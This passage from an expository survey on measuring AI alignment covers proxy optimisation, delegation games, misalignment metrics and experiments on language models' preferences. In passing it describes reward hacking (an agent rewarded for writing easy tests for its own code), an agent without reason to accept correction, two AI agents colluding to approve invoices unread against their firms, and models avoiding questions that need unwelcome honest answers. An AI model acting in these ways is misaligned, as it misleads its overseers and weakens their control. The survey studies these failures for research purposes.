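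If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, true utility grows without limit as the KL penalty is relaxed. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models and found their scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for text that one of the models greatly overrated. Using the most overrated example they found 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only 0.026, while greatly increasing the KL divergence. However, they doubt that the errors are independent of true utility, and they warn that future reward models may have heavier tails.

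### Optimising less

Another response is for A to stop before the proxy reaches its maximum. In the two-good example, H does best if A stops at x₁ = 5 and still gains if A stops anywhere below 9.47. But A's objective doesn't include x₂, so A can't use it to determine where to stop.

A quantiliser is an agent that picks at random from the best actions in some familiar set, for example the top 10% by its own objective. A 10% cutoff makes any action at most ten times as likely as in the original set, so the chance of a disaster can rise from 1 in 10,000 to at most 1 in 1,000. The method assumes that dangerous actions are rare in the original set. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that a quantiliser that improves itself or builds new agents has no special reason to make its successors quantilisers.

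Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that an agent's capability must be limited if it pursues a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. They consider environments where an untrained agent is harmless, but a highly capable agent with an arbitrary objective would do great damage. An untrained humanoid robot would fall over, while a superintelligent one might rearrange the world to produce whatever images its objective rewarded. Under their conditions, a very capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. They also prove that the right limit on capability avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

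The model assumes that the proxy depends on the environment only through the designer's preferences. This assumption fails if the designer watches what the agent does and revises the objective in response, so the result applies to objectives that stay fixed.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that optimising less strongly would reduce an agent's performance on everything, and so would be a poor safety measure. It gives more support to limiting how far ahead training rewards the agent for planning. For example, if one agent writes both a program and its tests, training can reward it for writing easy tests. Rewarding each step separately, based on an overseer's approval of that step, removes this incentive. The overseer must still be able to judge the steps, and a very capable agent might exploit the overseer's mistakes.

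### Correcting the objective along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to let the human replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This guarantees nothing by itself, because the robot might destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the human could react. In the worst case, the human does best by switching it off immediately.

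They therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces omitted attributes only when it needs the resources to improve the proxy. If the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities, small efficient improvements in the proxy also increase the human's utility. The human can then update the proxy's list of attributes as the sensitivities change. From (1, 8), H would ask for more of the first good, and A would use the spare unit and then start taking from the second. H would stop A at (5, 5), where the sensitivities are equal. This is better for H than forbidding A to change x₂, which left H at (2, 8).

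With more attributes, the process may stop before reaching the best state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it reaches the human's optimum if each proxy contains the most and least sensitive attributes and the robot leaves all the others unchanged. The robot must therefore be able to avoid side effects, and the human must know which attributes matter most at each step.

The robot must also change the world more slowly than the human can react. If A could get from (5, 5) to (9.9, 0.1) between two checks, H would discover the problem only after the loss. The human must remain able to change the objective, too. In the off-switch game, the robot had a reason to accept correction because its payoff was the same as the human's, but an agent that cares only about x₁ has no such reason.

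Feedback can also repair a proxy without making it correct everywhere. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its corrected proxy is unhackable relative to a set containing only a reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the corrected proxy. If the optimal policy scores higher than the reference policy on this proxy, its true reward is therefore at least as high. The guarantee doesn't cover the policies the agent might follow while learning.

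## Alignment among more than two parties

The methods for correcting an objective assume one human and one AI system, but many systems serve several people, affect others, and deal with other AI systems. Adding even a third party changes what misalignment can mean. If B's preferences are the opposite of A's, and C's are the opposite of B's, then C's are the same as A's, so three agents who care about the outcome can't all have opposite preferences. When one indivisible prize goes to one of three people, the correlation between any two people's utilities is −0.5, and no group of three can have a lower average correlation between pairs.

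### Delegation games

Sourbut and colleagues study delegation games, in which several principals each have their own agent and only the agents act. One table gives the agents' utilities, and another gives the principals'. In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between the motorway and a beach road, and congestion makes choosing the same route worse.

| | Cars' utilities | Passengers' utilities |
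|---|---|---|
| **Both take the motorway** | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| **Motorway, beach road** | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| **Beach road, motorway** | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| **Both take the beach road** | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it. The passengers then get 5 in total, when they could have had 10 if the first car alone had taken the beach road. This is partly a control problem, because the first car doesn't share its passenger's preference for seeing the sea. It is also a cooperation problem, because the cars could have raised even their own total from 6 to 8 by taking different routes.

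Control and cooperation can each fail because of what the agents want or because of how competent they are, which gives four measures.

| | What it compares | When it is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Individual alignment (IA)** | An agent's preferences and its principal's | They are identical |
| **Individual capability (IC)** | What an agent gets and the best and worst it could get, given what the others do | The agent plays a best response |
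| **Collective alignment (CA)** | Each agent's preferences and the agents' total utility | All the agents have identical preferences |
| **Collective capability (CC)** | The agents' total utility and what they would get in their worst equilibrium | Perfectly rational agents reach the highest possible total |

Sourbut and colleagues measure individual alignment by shifting and rescaling the agent's and principal's utilities to a standard form. The alignment is 1 minus half the distance between the two standardized utilities. With the standard form they use in their experiments, this equals 1 minus the correlation distance √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two utilities.

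An agent scores 0.29 if its utilities have zero correlation with its principal's. Among H's assistants, Copy would score 1, Near 0.68, Top-only 0.37, Unrelated 0.29 and Opposite 0. An assistant with no preferences would score 0.5. In the driving example, the first car scores 0.24 and the second 0.90.

Some other ways of measuring distance give a score of 0 to agents that aren't exact opposites. Suppose we scale utilities from −1 to 1 and measure distance by the outcome where two agents differ most. Then an agent with utilities −1, 0 and 1 is as far from one with 1, 1 and −1 as from its exact opposite, 1, 0 and −1, so both pairs score 0. Sourbut and colleagues exclude this simpler distance from their general definition for this reason, although they use it in a worked example, where the cars score 1/3 and 5/6.

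Individual capability has the same form as Kosoy's measure, except that it uses the player's own utility:

IC = (actual utility − worst available) / (best available − worst available).

To measure collective alignment, Sourbut and colleagues imagine an agent that wants only the highest total utility. They measure each real agent's distance from it, average the distances, giving more weight to agents whose utilities vary more, and subtract the result from 1. When two agents' utilities vary by the same amount, the formula reduces to the one for individual alignment. The two cars score 0.35, and the players in the earlier prisoner's dilemma score 0.08.

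The weighting makes the score depend on the units used to measure each agent's utility. Two opposed agents have a collective alignment of 0 if their utilities vary equally, but multiplying one agent's utilities by ten raises the score to 0.67. This rise is meaningful only if the agents share a common unit, in which case letting the agent with more at stake decide secures most of what the two could want between them.

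Collective capability depends on how the agents play. Let w be the agents' average utility, w\* the highest average they could reach, and w₀ the average in their worst Nash equilibrium. If agents make mistakes, the average could fall further, to w_ε. Their collective capability is δ if they are sure to get at least

w_ε + δ(w\* − w₀).

In the driving example, w₀ is 3 and w\* is 4. If the cars made no mistakes and had a collective capability of 0.5, they would average at least 3.5.

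The two capability measures can conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is a player's worst response, so a player who cooperates has an individual capability of 0, yet high collective capability requires both players to cooperate. When Sourbut and colleagues estimate the measures from data, they avoid this conflict by observing the agents both alone and together.

### Independence of the four measures

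Sourbut and colleagues set five requirements for their measures:

- Each measure can take any value, whatever the values of the other three.
- Individual alignment is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposed ones. Collective alignment is 1 only if all preferences are identical.
- Fully capable agents achieve the highest total for themselves, and also for their principals if each agent is perfectly aligned with its own.
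- If collective alignment is 1, all the players can have their favourite outcome at once.
- Changes of scale that leave preferences the same don't affect the individual measures. Changes that also leave the ranking by total utility the same don't affect the collective ones.

The measures meet these requirements, except that the third requirement's guarantee to the principals needs an extra condition, and the last requirement has a technical exception for collective alignment.

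Agents can meet the first requirement by working well together against their principals' wishes. Suppose two firms each use an AI agent to check the other's invoices, and both agents want only to finish quickly. If they agree to approve everything unread, they cooperate well, but their greater collective capability leaves the firms worse off.

### Loyal agents and bad joint results

Perfect alignment between every agent and its own principal doesn't guarantee a good result. Suppose two principals face a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each 0.99 and mutual defection 0.01, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player 0. Each agent shares its principal's preferences exactly, so the agents have the same conflict as the principals. Defecting is the best either agent can do for its principal by acting alone, so both defect. Each principal then gets 0.98 less than under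 mutual cooperation, almost the full range of their utilities.

High collective alignment doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. In the traveller's dilemma, two people each claim a whole number of pounds from 2 to 100 for identical lost luggage. Both receive the lower claim, but whoever claimed less gets 2 extra and the other gets 2 less. If both claim 100, one can gain by claiming 99, then the other by claiming 98, and so on. In the only equilibrium, both claim 2. Yet their collective alignment is 0.92, because in most outcomes both payoffs depend mostly on the lower claim. As the number of possible claims grows, collective alignment approaches 1 and the loss at equilibrium approaches the whole range of payoffs.

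Even if the agents also cooperate perfectly, they may weigh their principals' interests wrongly. Suppose outcome X gives the first principal 10 and the second 0, while Y gives them 0 and 4. The second agent uses its principal's numbers, but the first divides its principal's by ten. This leaves its preferences unchanged, so each agent is still perfectly aligned with its principal. The agents' total is 1 for X and 4 for Y, so they choose Y, and the principals get a total of 4 instead of 10.

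Sourbut and colleagues prove that the result here is at least Pareto optimal for the principals, meaning no alternative would help one without hurting another. Y meets this condition because moving to X would hurt the second principal. The highest total is guaranteed only if the agents' utilities also have the same relative scale as their principals'. In practice, an agent's utilities have no natural scale, and the balance between principals might depend on who gave more forceful instructions or has more to trade.

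### The bound on the principals' loss

These causes of loss appear as separate terms in the main theorem. A hat marks the principals' quantities, n is the number of principals, and σ is what the agents do.

ŵ\* − ŵ(σ) ≤ (4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r\*[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w\* − w₀)] + R(σ)

The left side is the principals' regret, which is the highest average utility they could have had minus the average they got. The first term on the right is the most they can lose from differences between their agents' preferences and their own. It gives more weight to principals whose utilities vary more, as measured by m̂ᵢ. K depends on the distance measure, and can be 1 for the one used in the experiments.

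The expression in square brackets is what the agents can lose for themselves through individual mistakes and through failure to cooperate, in that order. The factor r\* converts this loss from the agents' units to the principals'. r\* lies between the smallest and largest of the ratios m̂ᵢ/mᵢ, where mᵢ measures how much agent i's utilities vary. The remainder, R(σ), covers the loss from striking the wrong balance between principals. We can choose r\* so that R(σ) is 0 if all the ratios are equal or the agents' collective alignment is 1.

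In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where both defect and get 1 instead of 3, the bound is exact for agents that copy their principals' utilities. The first term is 0, the agents make no mistakes, and their collective capability is 0, so the bound is 3 − 1 = 2. In other games the bound can be much looser. It can also be large for agents that make only small mistakes. Sourbut and colleagues construct games in which rational agents achieve everyone's favourite outcome, but agents that fall slightly short of their best responses can end up with almost nothing.

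Collective alignment has its own bound. Let w₊ be the average utility if every player could have their favourite outcome at once. Then

w₊ − w\* ≤ (K Σ mᵢ/n)(1 − CA).

Multiplying the left side by the number of players gives the loss that Stavrianos attributed to misalignment. In the prisoner's dilemma, the left side is 5 − 3 = 2 per player, and the bound is 3.5.

### Experiments on random games

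Sourbut and colleagues checked these results on games for which they drew the players' utilities at random and then adjusted those utilities until the two kinds of alignment had the required values. They found every outcome that agents with the given capabilities might reach and averaged the principals' welfare over those outcomes. In one experiment, they varied one measure at a time and held the other three at 0.9. They used 25 games at each step, each with about ten outcomes.

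The principals did better as each measure rose. Alignment mattered more than capability in these small games, where coordination is easy. Low collective alignment limited what the principals could get even when conditions were otherwise good. The same pattern held in games with up to about 1,000 outcomes, though the bounds became looser. The experiments covered only outcomes in which no player randomised, because no known method finds all the randomised near-equilibria of large games. The results illustrate how the definitions behave but don't show how often real AI systems fail in each way.

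In a second set of experiments, Sourbut and colleagues tried to estimate the four measures from a limited number of observed outcomes in 100 random games. Alignment was far easier to estimate than capability. An observer who knows the utilities in a sample of outcomes can estimate alignment by comparing them directly. But measuring capability requires knowing what other outcomes the agents could have achieved, and competent agents may never produce them.

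### The chance of drawing two opponents

Delegation games require a utility function for every party. The measure that Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) propose in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* requires only each agent's goal in each "problem area", such as grocery shopping. They adapt a model of public controversy and define misalignment in an area as the probability that two randomly chosen agents, human or AI, hold conflicting goals. The conflict c between two agents ranges from 0 for compatible goals to 1 for mutually exclusive ones.

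They also let agents differ in how much they care. If agents i and j give an area importance wᵢ and wⱼ, between 0 and 1, the area's misalignment is the average over all pairs of

cᵢⱼ × √(wᵢwⱼ).

Overall misalignment is the average across areas. In one example, a retailer uses an AI system to recommend products. The customer wants cheap, convenient groceries and to avoid impulse purchases of household goods. The retailer wants to profit from groceries and clear its stock of household goods. The AI system always tries to make the customer spend as much as possible. Kierans and colleagues chose the conflict and importance figures themselves.

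| | Groceries | Household goods |
|---|---|---|
| **Customer and retailer** | 0.1 × √(0.8 × 0.9) = 0.085 | 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.7) = 0.324 |
| **Customer and recommender** | 0.1 × √(0.8 × 1) = 0.089 | 0.9 × √(0.6 × 1) = 0.697 |
| **Retailer and recommender** | 0.1 × √(0.9 × 1) = 0.095 | 0.3 × √(0.7 × 1) = 0.251 |
| **Average** | 0.09 | 0.42 |

The overall score is 0.26. The separate scores are more useful, because they show that the same three parties are well aligned on groceries but poorly aligned on household goods. More than half of the conflict over household goods is between the customer and the recommender, and the recommender also conflicts somewhat with the retailer that employs it.

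Kierans and colleagues say that if agents are evenly divided among k mutually exclusive goals, misalignment is always below (k − 1)/k, which is 1/2 for two goals. But two agents with opposed goals score 1, because the only pair we can draw is in conflict. Their own formula for n agents confirms this:

n(k − 1) / (k(n − 1)).

With two goals, the score is 1 for two agents, 0.56 for ten and 0.5005 for 1,000. The supposed ceiling of 0.5 is therefore a limit that the score approaches from above as the population grows. The score falls because each agent in a larger group has a greater share of the others on its own side, even though the two sides are as opposed as before.

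A more serious problem is that the score counts every agent equally. If 999 people share a goal and one AI system has the opposite goal, only 999 of the 499,500 pairs are in conflict, so the score is 0.002. This is the correct probability that two randomly chosen agents are opponents, but it is a poor measure of the danger if the AI system controls the electricity supply. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out agents' power.

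The model also gives two agents with the same goal a conflict score of 0, even when only one of them can achieve it. Charles and Francis, for example, each wanted to hold Milan. They would score 1 only if each goal specified who holds the city. Even then, the model can't distinguish people who help each other from people whose goals are unrelated, because both score 0.

The overall average also depends on how finely we divide the areas, since an area nobody cares about adds a 0 that lowers the average. Kierans and colleagues consider a population of self-driving cars and pedestrians and eight kinds of traffic event, from collisions to ignored stop signs. Cars and pedestrians want to avoid all of these events but may disagree about how to do so. With equal numbers of cars and pedestrians and complete conflict in every area, the overall score is about 0.11, because pedestrians care little about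 most of the events, while the score for the single area of collisions with pedestrians is 0.35.

### Judging rules by several people's values

Instead of comparing the parties with each other, we can ask whether the rules they live under serve their values. Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, represent a value as a preference over changes in the world. For each person and value, a number from −1 to 1 shows how much better or worse one state is than another. A norm, such as a tax, changes where actions lead. Its alignment with a value is the average of these numbers over every step of every path the world could take under the norm:

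alignment = (sum of the preferences for each step) / (total number of steps).

A repeated prisoner's dilemma illustrates alignment with a value, in this case equality. In each round, two players get 6 each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the other player gets 0. Inequality is the difference between the players' accumulated gains, divided by the larger gain. A round is good if it reduces inequality and bad if it increases it.

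Suppose both players cooperate twice, and then one defects while the other cooperates. Three possible tax rules give the following results.

| | Accumulated gains | Inequality | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No tax** | 21, 12 | 0.43 | −0.143 |
| **Flat tax of one third** | 14, 8 | 0.43 | −0.143 |
| **Tax of 0 on gains of 0 or 3, 3 on 6, and 5 on 9** | 10, 6 | 0.40 | −0.133 |

The flat tax does no better than no tax because it reduces both players' gains in the same proportion. Sierra and colleagues sampled 20,000 ten-round games for each combination of rule and behaviour. With this measure of equality, the incremental tax in the last row was best aligned whenever one player always made the same move and the other moved at random. If both moved at random, no rule was better than the others, because neither player had a lasting advantage.

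Random players don't respond to incentives, although one purpose of a norm is to change behaviour. Under the incremental tax, two cooperators keep 3 each, and so do two defectors, so the rule that best serves equality removes everything the players could gain by cooperating. To account for this loss, we would have to combine equality with another value, such as prosperity.

When several people each hold several values, the order in which we combine their ratings can also change the result. Suppose Ana rates a change +1 for security and −1 for privacy, and Ben rates it −1 for security and +1 for privacy. If each takes their lower rating as their verdict, both verdicts are −1, and so is the average. If we instead average their ratings for each value first, security and privacy both get 0, so taking the lower score gives 0. The group opposes the change under the first method and is indifferent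 under the second. Sierra and colleagues show that the order makes no difference if we use averages throughout, but they leave the choice of method open. People may have good reason not to let one value compensate for another, as averaging does.

### Direct and social alignment

The word "alignment" often leaves unclear whose goals count. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call an AI system directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, and socially aligned if its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account everyone it affects. They give the example of Mark, whose recommendation system keeps people on a social network but increases political polarisation. If Mark is dismayed to learn this, the system has failed at direct alignment, because he gave it too narrow a goal. If he knows and doesn't mind, the system may be directly aligned, but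 it isn't socially aligned.

The difference between the two is externalities, which are effects on people who haven't agreed to them or been compensated for them. Social alignment requires a system to give these effects their proper weight, but not always to avoid them. For example, society might accept a system that displaces some workers if its benefits are large enough.

Economists often decide how to weight people's utilities by using a social welfare function, which scores each option based on those utilities. A utilitarian function adds them up, while one based on John Rawls's philosophy uses only the worst-off person's utility. Sourbut and colleagues use a utilitarian function, which requires a common unit for different people's utilities.

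Individual rankings alone often don't produce a consistent group ranking. Suppose three voters rank three options as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any method of combining rankings that meets a few conditions he considered reasonable either runs into such problems in some cases or lets one person decide everything.

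Korinek and Balwit therefore ask only that an AI system respect the comparisons on which society agrees. If all three voters also put a fourth option, D, last, a socially aligned system will not choose D when another option is available, but it may choose any of A, B and C. This requirement resembles the strict version of Worley's condition, where an AI has to follow H's preferences only where H has them. Social alignment becomes easier to satisfy as people disagree more. If two people have opposite preferences, they agree on no comparison, so any system is socially aligned with them.

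Korinek and Balwit suggest that near-universal agreement might be enough, which would settle more comparisons. But this can bring back Condorcet's circle. Suppose ten people rank ten options in the same circular order, each starting at a different point. Nine of the ten then prefer each option to the next one round the circle, including the last to the first. A 90% rule would forbid every choice, because 90% of the people would prefer the option before it. For some questions, a society needs an agreed decision procedure, which Korinek and Balwit consider a central task of AI governance.

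Agreement also tends to shrink as a group grows. The workers, shareholders and suppliers of a company may all want its AI system to take customers from a rival. The system can then be aligned with all of them while the rival's workers and shareholders would want it switched off.

### The cost of reaching agreement

People sometimes disagree about an option because they expect different results from it, and exchanging information could then help. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) studies how many messages agents need to reach agreement. The model has N agents and M tasks. Each task has up to D possible states and a function f that gives each state a value from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which state is true. They take turns sending messages, such as their current estimate of f, and each rules out states that don't fit what it has heard.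 They agree once their estimates are within ε of each other on every task, except with a small probability δ.

In 1976, the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that rational agents who start with the same beliefs can't knowingly continue to disagree. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson later showed that two such agents need at most about 1/(δε²) messages, however many states there are. Nayebi drops the assumption of shared initial beliefs, which is implausible for a person and a machine, and proves that the number of messages is at most of the order of

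MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

For two agents and one task, this becomes D + 1/(ε²δ²). If ε and δ are both 0.1, the second term is 10,000. D grows much faster, because each yes-or-no feature of the task doubles the number of states. With 20 features there are about a million states, and with 30 there are over a billion. Going from two agents to four also multiplies the first term by 4 and the second by 128.

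These figures are upper limits and leave out constant factors, so agreement might take far fewer messages in a particular case. Nayebi also proves lower bounds and concludes from them that nothing can speed up the process when the number of tasks or agents is exponentially large. If the agents have limited computing power and their messages are noisy, the work needed to reach agreement grows exponentially with the number of states. He recommends avoiding large task spaces where possible.

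The agents in this model have to agree about the expected value of f, which is the same function for all of them, but they don't have to want f to be high. Two chess players could exchange messages until they agreed that White had a 70% chance of winning, and still want opposite results. Nayebi's framework includes cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as a special case, with f as the reward that the human and the robot share. His bounds therefore describe how hard it is to reach agreement when the parties are willing to cooperate and have no reason to lie.

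## Measuring the preferences of existing AI systems

Every measure of alignment needs both parties' preferences as input. The table for H and the five assistants listed them, but nobody has such a list for a language model. Its developers know what they trained it on, but they can't infer from that how it would rank two outcomes that weren't compared in training. Researchers therefore offer a model many choices and look for a utility function that fits its answers.

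### Utilities from forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied this method to 23 language models. Their 500 outcomes were short descriptions such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". In each prompt, they gave the model two outcomes and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually repeated each prompt ten times, and swapped the order of the outcomes in case the model favoured one position.

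A model may answer the same question differently each time, so the fitted utilities have to allow for noise. The method treats the utility of an outcome o as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). The model chooses x over y when x's draw is higher, which has probability

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose every variance is 0.5, and a model picks w over x 84% of the time and x over y 84% of the time. Both gaps in mean utility are then 1, so the gap between w and y is 2, and the model should pick w over y about 98% of the time. If predictions like this hold across thousands of pairs, one utility function describes the choices well. If the model usually picks y over w, its choices form a cycle and no utility function fits them.

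More capable models made more coherent choices. In the largest ones, the chance that preferences among three random outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%, and the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately. Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a utility to each gamble as a whole and compared it with the expected utility of the gamble's prizes. The average gap between the two shrank as capability rose. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

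More capable models also had more similar utilities, even when different developers built them. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data causes this similarity.

Their most widely discussed result concerns human lives. For each country, they fitted the utility of saving N lives with the curve a ln N + b, then calculated an exchange rate, the number of lives in one country with the same utility as one life in another. GPT-4o appeared to value one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power (b₁ − b₂)/a. A rate of ten to one therefore requires a utility gap, b₁ − b₂, of 2.3 if a is 1, but only 0.23 if a is 0.1. The less a model's choices respond to the number of lives, the more a small error in the fitted utilities distorts the exchange rate.

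### Training towards a simulated assembly

Mazeika and colleagues then tried to replace a small model's preferences with those of a citizens' assembly, a group selected at random to represent the population. They used a larger language model to simulate the assembly, with six citizens for each question. The citizens' profiles came from US census data, with a party affiliation added at random. Each citizen voted for one of two outcomes.

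The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to match the vote shares on 10,196 questions and tested it on 2,550 others. Its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. If the majority votes formed a ranking without ties, this would mean a rise in Kendall's τ from about 0.46 to 0.81. The model's political bias also fell.

The test was fairly easy because all the questions drew on the same 373 outcomes, and the average outcome appeared in about 55 training questions. The target was also one language model's prediction of how citizens would vote, and real citizens might agree with the trained model much less. After training changed its answers to forced choices, the model named its highest-utility option in 30.0% of open questions, down from 36.6% before training, so its new utilities did not explain most of its free answers.

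### Changes of format

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether such measurements stay the same under changes that shouldn't matter. They studied cultural alignment in five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Cultural alignment is how closely a model's answers match the views common in a particular culture.

In one experiment, Khan and colleagues asked the models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the option's text instead of its number. These trivial changes of format often moved the average answer by more than the standard deviation between the human answers from different countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

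In another experiment, GPT-4o rewrote each of 600 cover letters in two contrasting cultural styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated both versions. Khan and colleagues varied how they asked for the ratings and calculated the effect on each of six cultural dimensions.

| Change | Smallest and largest effect | Dimensions with a significant effect (p < 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
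| **Comparing two letters or rating each alone** | 0.025 to 0.168 | 3 of 6 |
| **Four, five or six points on the rating scale** | 0.031 to 0.088 | 5 of 6 |
| **Acting as hiring manager, applicant or career coach** | 0.064 to 0.367 | 3 of 6 |
| **Giving reasons first or not** | 0.015 to 0.770 | 3 of 6 |

The effect sizes in the first and last rows may be misleading because the formula, as printed, multiplies each condition's average rating by its share of all the ratings before subtracting. If one condition supplied three quarters of the ratings and both averaged 0.6, the formula would give 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.3 instead of zero. This may explain why an effect of 0.298 in the last row isn't significant while one of 0.076 in the first row is. The significance tests reshuffle the ratings between groups of fixed size, so they don't have this problem.

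Some of the changes could also be justified. A model that explains its reasoning first may judge the letters more carefully, and a hiring manager may reasonably look for different things than an applicant would. The number of points on the scale had a significant but small effect on five of the six dimensions, which is harder to justify.

Mazeika and colleagues had found nearly the opposite in their own checks. They translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the wording, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini remained highly correlated across all these versions.

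The choice of outcomes probably accounts for much of the difference. The list of 500 includes an asteroid that devastates the Earth, which a model will rank far below a kayak under any version of the question. Such extreme outcomes dominate a correlation. If H and Near both rated a fifth outcome at −100, their correlation would rise from 0.8 to 0.9999, even though they still disagreed about w and x. Survey questions and matched cover letters contain no such extremes, so small shifts are easier to see. Both findings can therefore be right, since the broad ranking can stay stable while the order of similar options changes.

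Khan and colleagues also asked the models to answer as people from particular countries would. The models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from each other. Prompts that a program had optimised for this task reduced the ratio to 1.94. If the country figures are averages over many people, part of the gap is an artefact, because averages lie closer together than individual answers do. Even so, asking a model to answer as a country's people would can't replace measuring what those people prefer.

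### Declining to choose

Forced choices leave no way to express indifference. Khan and colleagues re-examined how GPT-4o values lives by asking it to compare 11 countries in pairs, in both orders. On a four-point scale with no middle option, it favoured some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found, but on a five-point scale with a neutral option, it chose "No preference" every time.

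The appendix to *Utility Engineering* already contained a partial defence. When models have no clear preference, some always answer "A" and others always answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how models express indifference when they can't say so. They reason that averaging over both orders turns these answers into an even split, and that the fitted utilities then predict choices better. But Khan and colleagues also averaged over both orders, and the forced choices still produced a ranking of countries that position alone doesn't explain.

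At least two other explanations are possible. GPT-4o may have weak preferences between nationalities that it overrides when it can answer that they are equal, or the forced choices may have produced a pattern that doesn't guide its other behaviour. Khan and colleagues favour the second explanation, but they tested only one model and used average ratings instead of fitted exchange rates. They also don't claim that such evaluations are fundamentally invalid. GPT-4o has preferences between nationalities if a preference is just a forced choice, but its neutral answers are evidence against this if a preference is a judgment that explains choices.

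A neutral answer is ambiguous, since it can mean that two options are equally good or that the model doesn't compare them. Adding a small bonus to one option could distinguish these cases. If a model values saving ten lives in one country and saving ten in another equally, adding an eleventh life to one option should make it prefer that option. If it still has no preference, its ranking is incomplete, and a measure that records the pair as a tie is wrong.

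Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, examined neutral answers in 24 models. They measured each model's stated preferences by asking it to choose, in the abstract, between two of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. They measured its revealed preferences from its choices in 3,000 written dilemmas where the values conflicted. They ranked the values by each method, leaving out neutral answers, and correlated the two rankings.

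When models had to choose every time, the correlation between their answers to abstract questions and their choices in dilemmas varied widely between models. When they could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, they did so between 48.2% and 100% of the time, and their remaining answers matched their choices in the dilemmas better. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

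The fall doesn't mean that those models acted against their values, because many declined to choose in most dilemmas and the rankings rested on the few choices that remained. The first result is more useful because it suggests that a preference a model volunteers predicts its other choices better than one it is forced to give. Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own stated ranking in its instructions before it faced the dilemmas, but this rarely brought its choices closer to the ranking and often moved them further away.

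### Choices that the model must carry out

Choosing an action in a written dilemma still has no consequences for the model. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models from ten providers start work on whichever task they chose. In one experiment, a model could do either a shorter or a longer version of the same task. When tedious and creative tasks were equally long, models were usually more likely to choose the shorter version of tedious work, such as sorting words, than of creative work, such as writing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models.

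In a second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They preferred explaining concepts to recommending products or making ethical judgments. They also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. The size of this effect implies that they would choose an otherwise similar question without that drawback about 86% of the time. This preference plausibly conflicts with users' interests, because users may most need an honest answer when they won't like it. However, assistants rarely choose between questions in ordinary use, and the experiment didn't test whether they give worse answers to the questions they avoid.

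The models' preferences agreed fairly closely for kinds of question (typical rank correlation 0.79) and less closely for professional tasks from different industries (about 0.5 to 0.6). More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions (r = −0.67). Without the models that strongly favoured one position on the page, this correlation was −0.60 for questions but only −0.25, and no longer significant, for professional tasks. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate coherence in revealed preferences.

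A model can have a coherent ranking that has no influence on how hard it works. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the forced-choice method with seven models. The outcomes were political policies and lives saved, with the lives grouped by religion, nationality or animal species. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The researchers then gave the models writing and translation tasks in a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the piece won. In one version of the prompt, this outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. A panel of three other models compared the pieces without seeing the promises.

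| First prompt compared with second | Share of comparisons won by the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **High-utility outcome, low-utility outcome** | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| **Urged to do well, not urged** | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| **"World-class" writer, "skilled" writer** | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| **Harmful outcome, no outcome** | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Promising the models outcomes they preferred made no detectable difference to their work. They could have done better, since their work improved when they were urged to do so, and the judges detected the improvement. The last row shows that promised consequences can affect the work, at least when they are harmful enough for developers to have trained models against them.

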